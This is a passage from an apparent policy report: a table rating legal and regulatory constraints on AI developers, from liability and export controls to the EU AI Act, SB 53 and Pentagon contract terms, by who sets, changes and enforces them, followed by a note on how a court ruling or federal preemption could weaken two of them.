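| Negligence and product liability | Judges and legislatures | Courts, over years; legislatures, by passing a shield | Judges and juries | Courts, when injured people sue | The American market | Fixed*: a broad shield is unlikely to pass within a year |
| Computer-misuse law | Congress | Congress, usually over years | Investigators and victims | Justice Department and victims, through the courts | No practical way to leave | Fixed: developers control neither the text nor enforcement, though its reach over accidents is uncertain |
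| Securities law | Congress and the SEC | Congress or the SEC, often over a year or more | The SEC and investors | The SEC and investors, through the courts | Access to public investors | Fixed*: too many other interests have a stake in it |
| Consumer protection | Congress and the states | Legislatures, slowly; officials can change priorities at once | FTC and state attorneys general | The same officials, through the courts | The consumer market | Fixed*: a developer that won over the FTC would still face the states |
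| Export controls | Congress and the Commerce Department | Commerce, within a day | Commerce, partly from company records | Commerce and Justice Departments | Foreign sales | Mixed*: a company must obey but can bargain for relief |
| Pentagon contract terms | Defense Department, after negotiation | The department, for new contracts | The department | The department, subject to the courts | Lost contracts and possibly a blacklisting | Fixed*: months of talks did not remove the demand for "all lawful uses" |
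| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | EU legislators; independent chairs, with company comments | EU institutions, usually over a year or more | Developers, outside evaluators and the AI Office | AI Office, up to 3% of turnover | The EU market | Mostly fixed*: companies shaped the details, but the office can reject a weak framework |
| Safety framework under SB 53 | The state wrote the duty; the developer writes the framework | The developer, at any time, with published reasons | Mostly the developer | California's attorney general, up to $1 million per violation | The California market | Authored: the company can amend a promise before breaking it |
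| White House accord | The White House and the signatories | The signatories, at any time | Auditors the company hires | Nobody, under the accord itself | Bad press and official displeasure | Authored*: each company chooses its own controls |
| Company policy outside any statute | The company | Its board, at any time | The company, with some outside review | Nobody directly, unless the company misleads people | Lost trust | Authored: no outsider has to approve a change |
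| Reported NSA request | The NSA, according to press reports | The NSA, at any time | Unknown | Nobody formally | Possible trouble in later reviews | Unclear*: the terms are secret and the NSA disputes the reports |

Two of these constraints could soon weaken. If the full appeals court rules for Anthropic, the Pentagon would find it harder to punish a company for refusing its terms, though it could still choose another supplier. If Congress overrides state AI laws without clearly protecting negligence claims, developers could gain a partial liability shield, even though no bill explicitly provides one.
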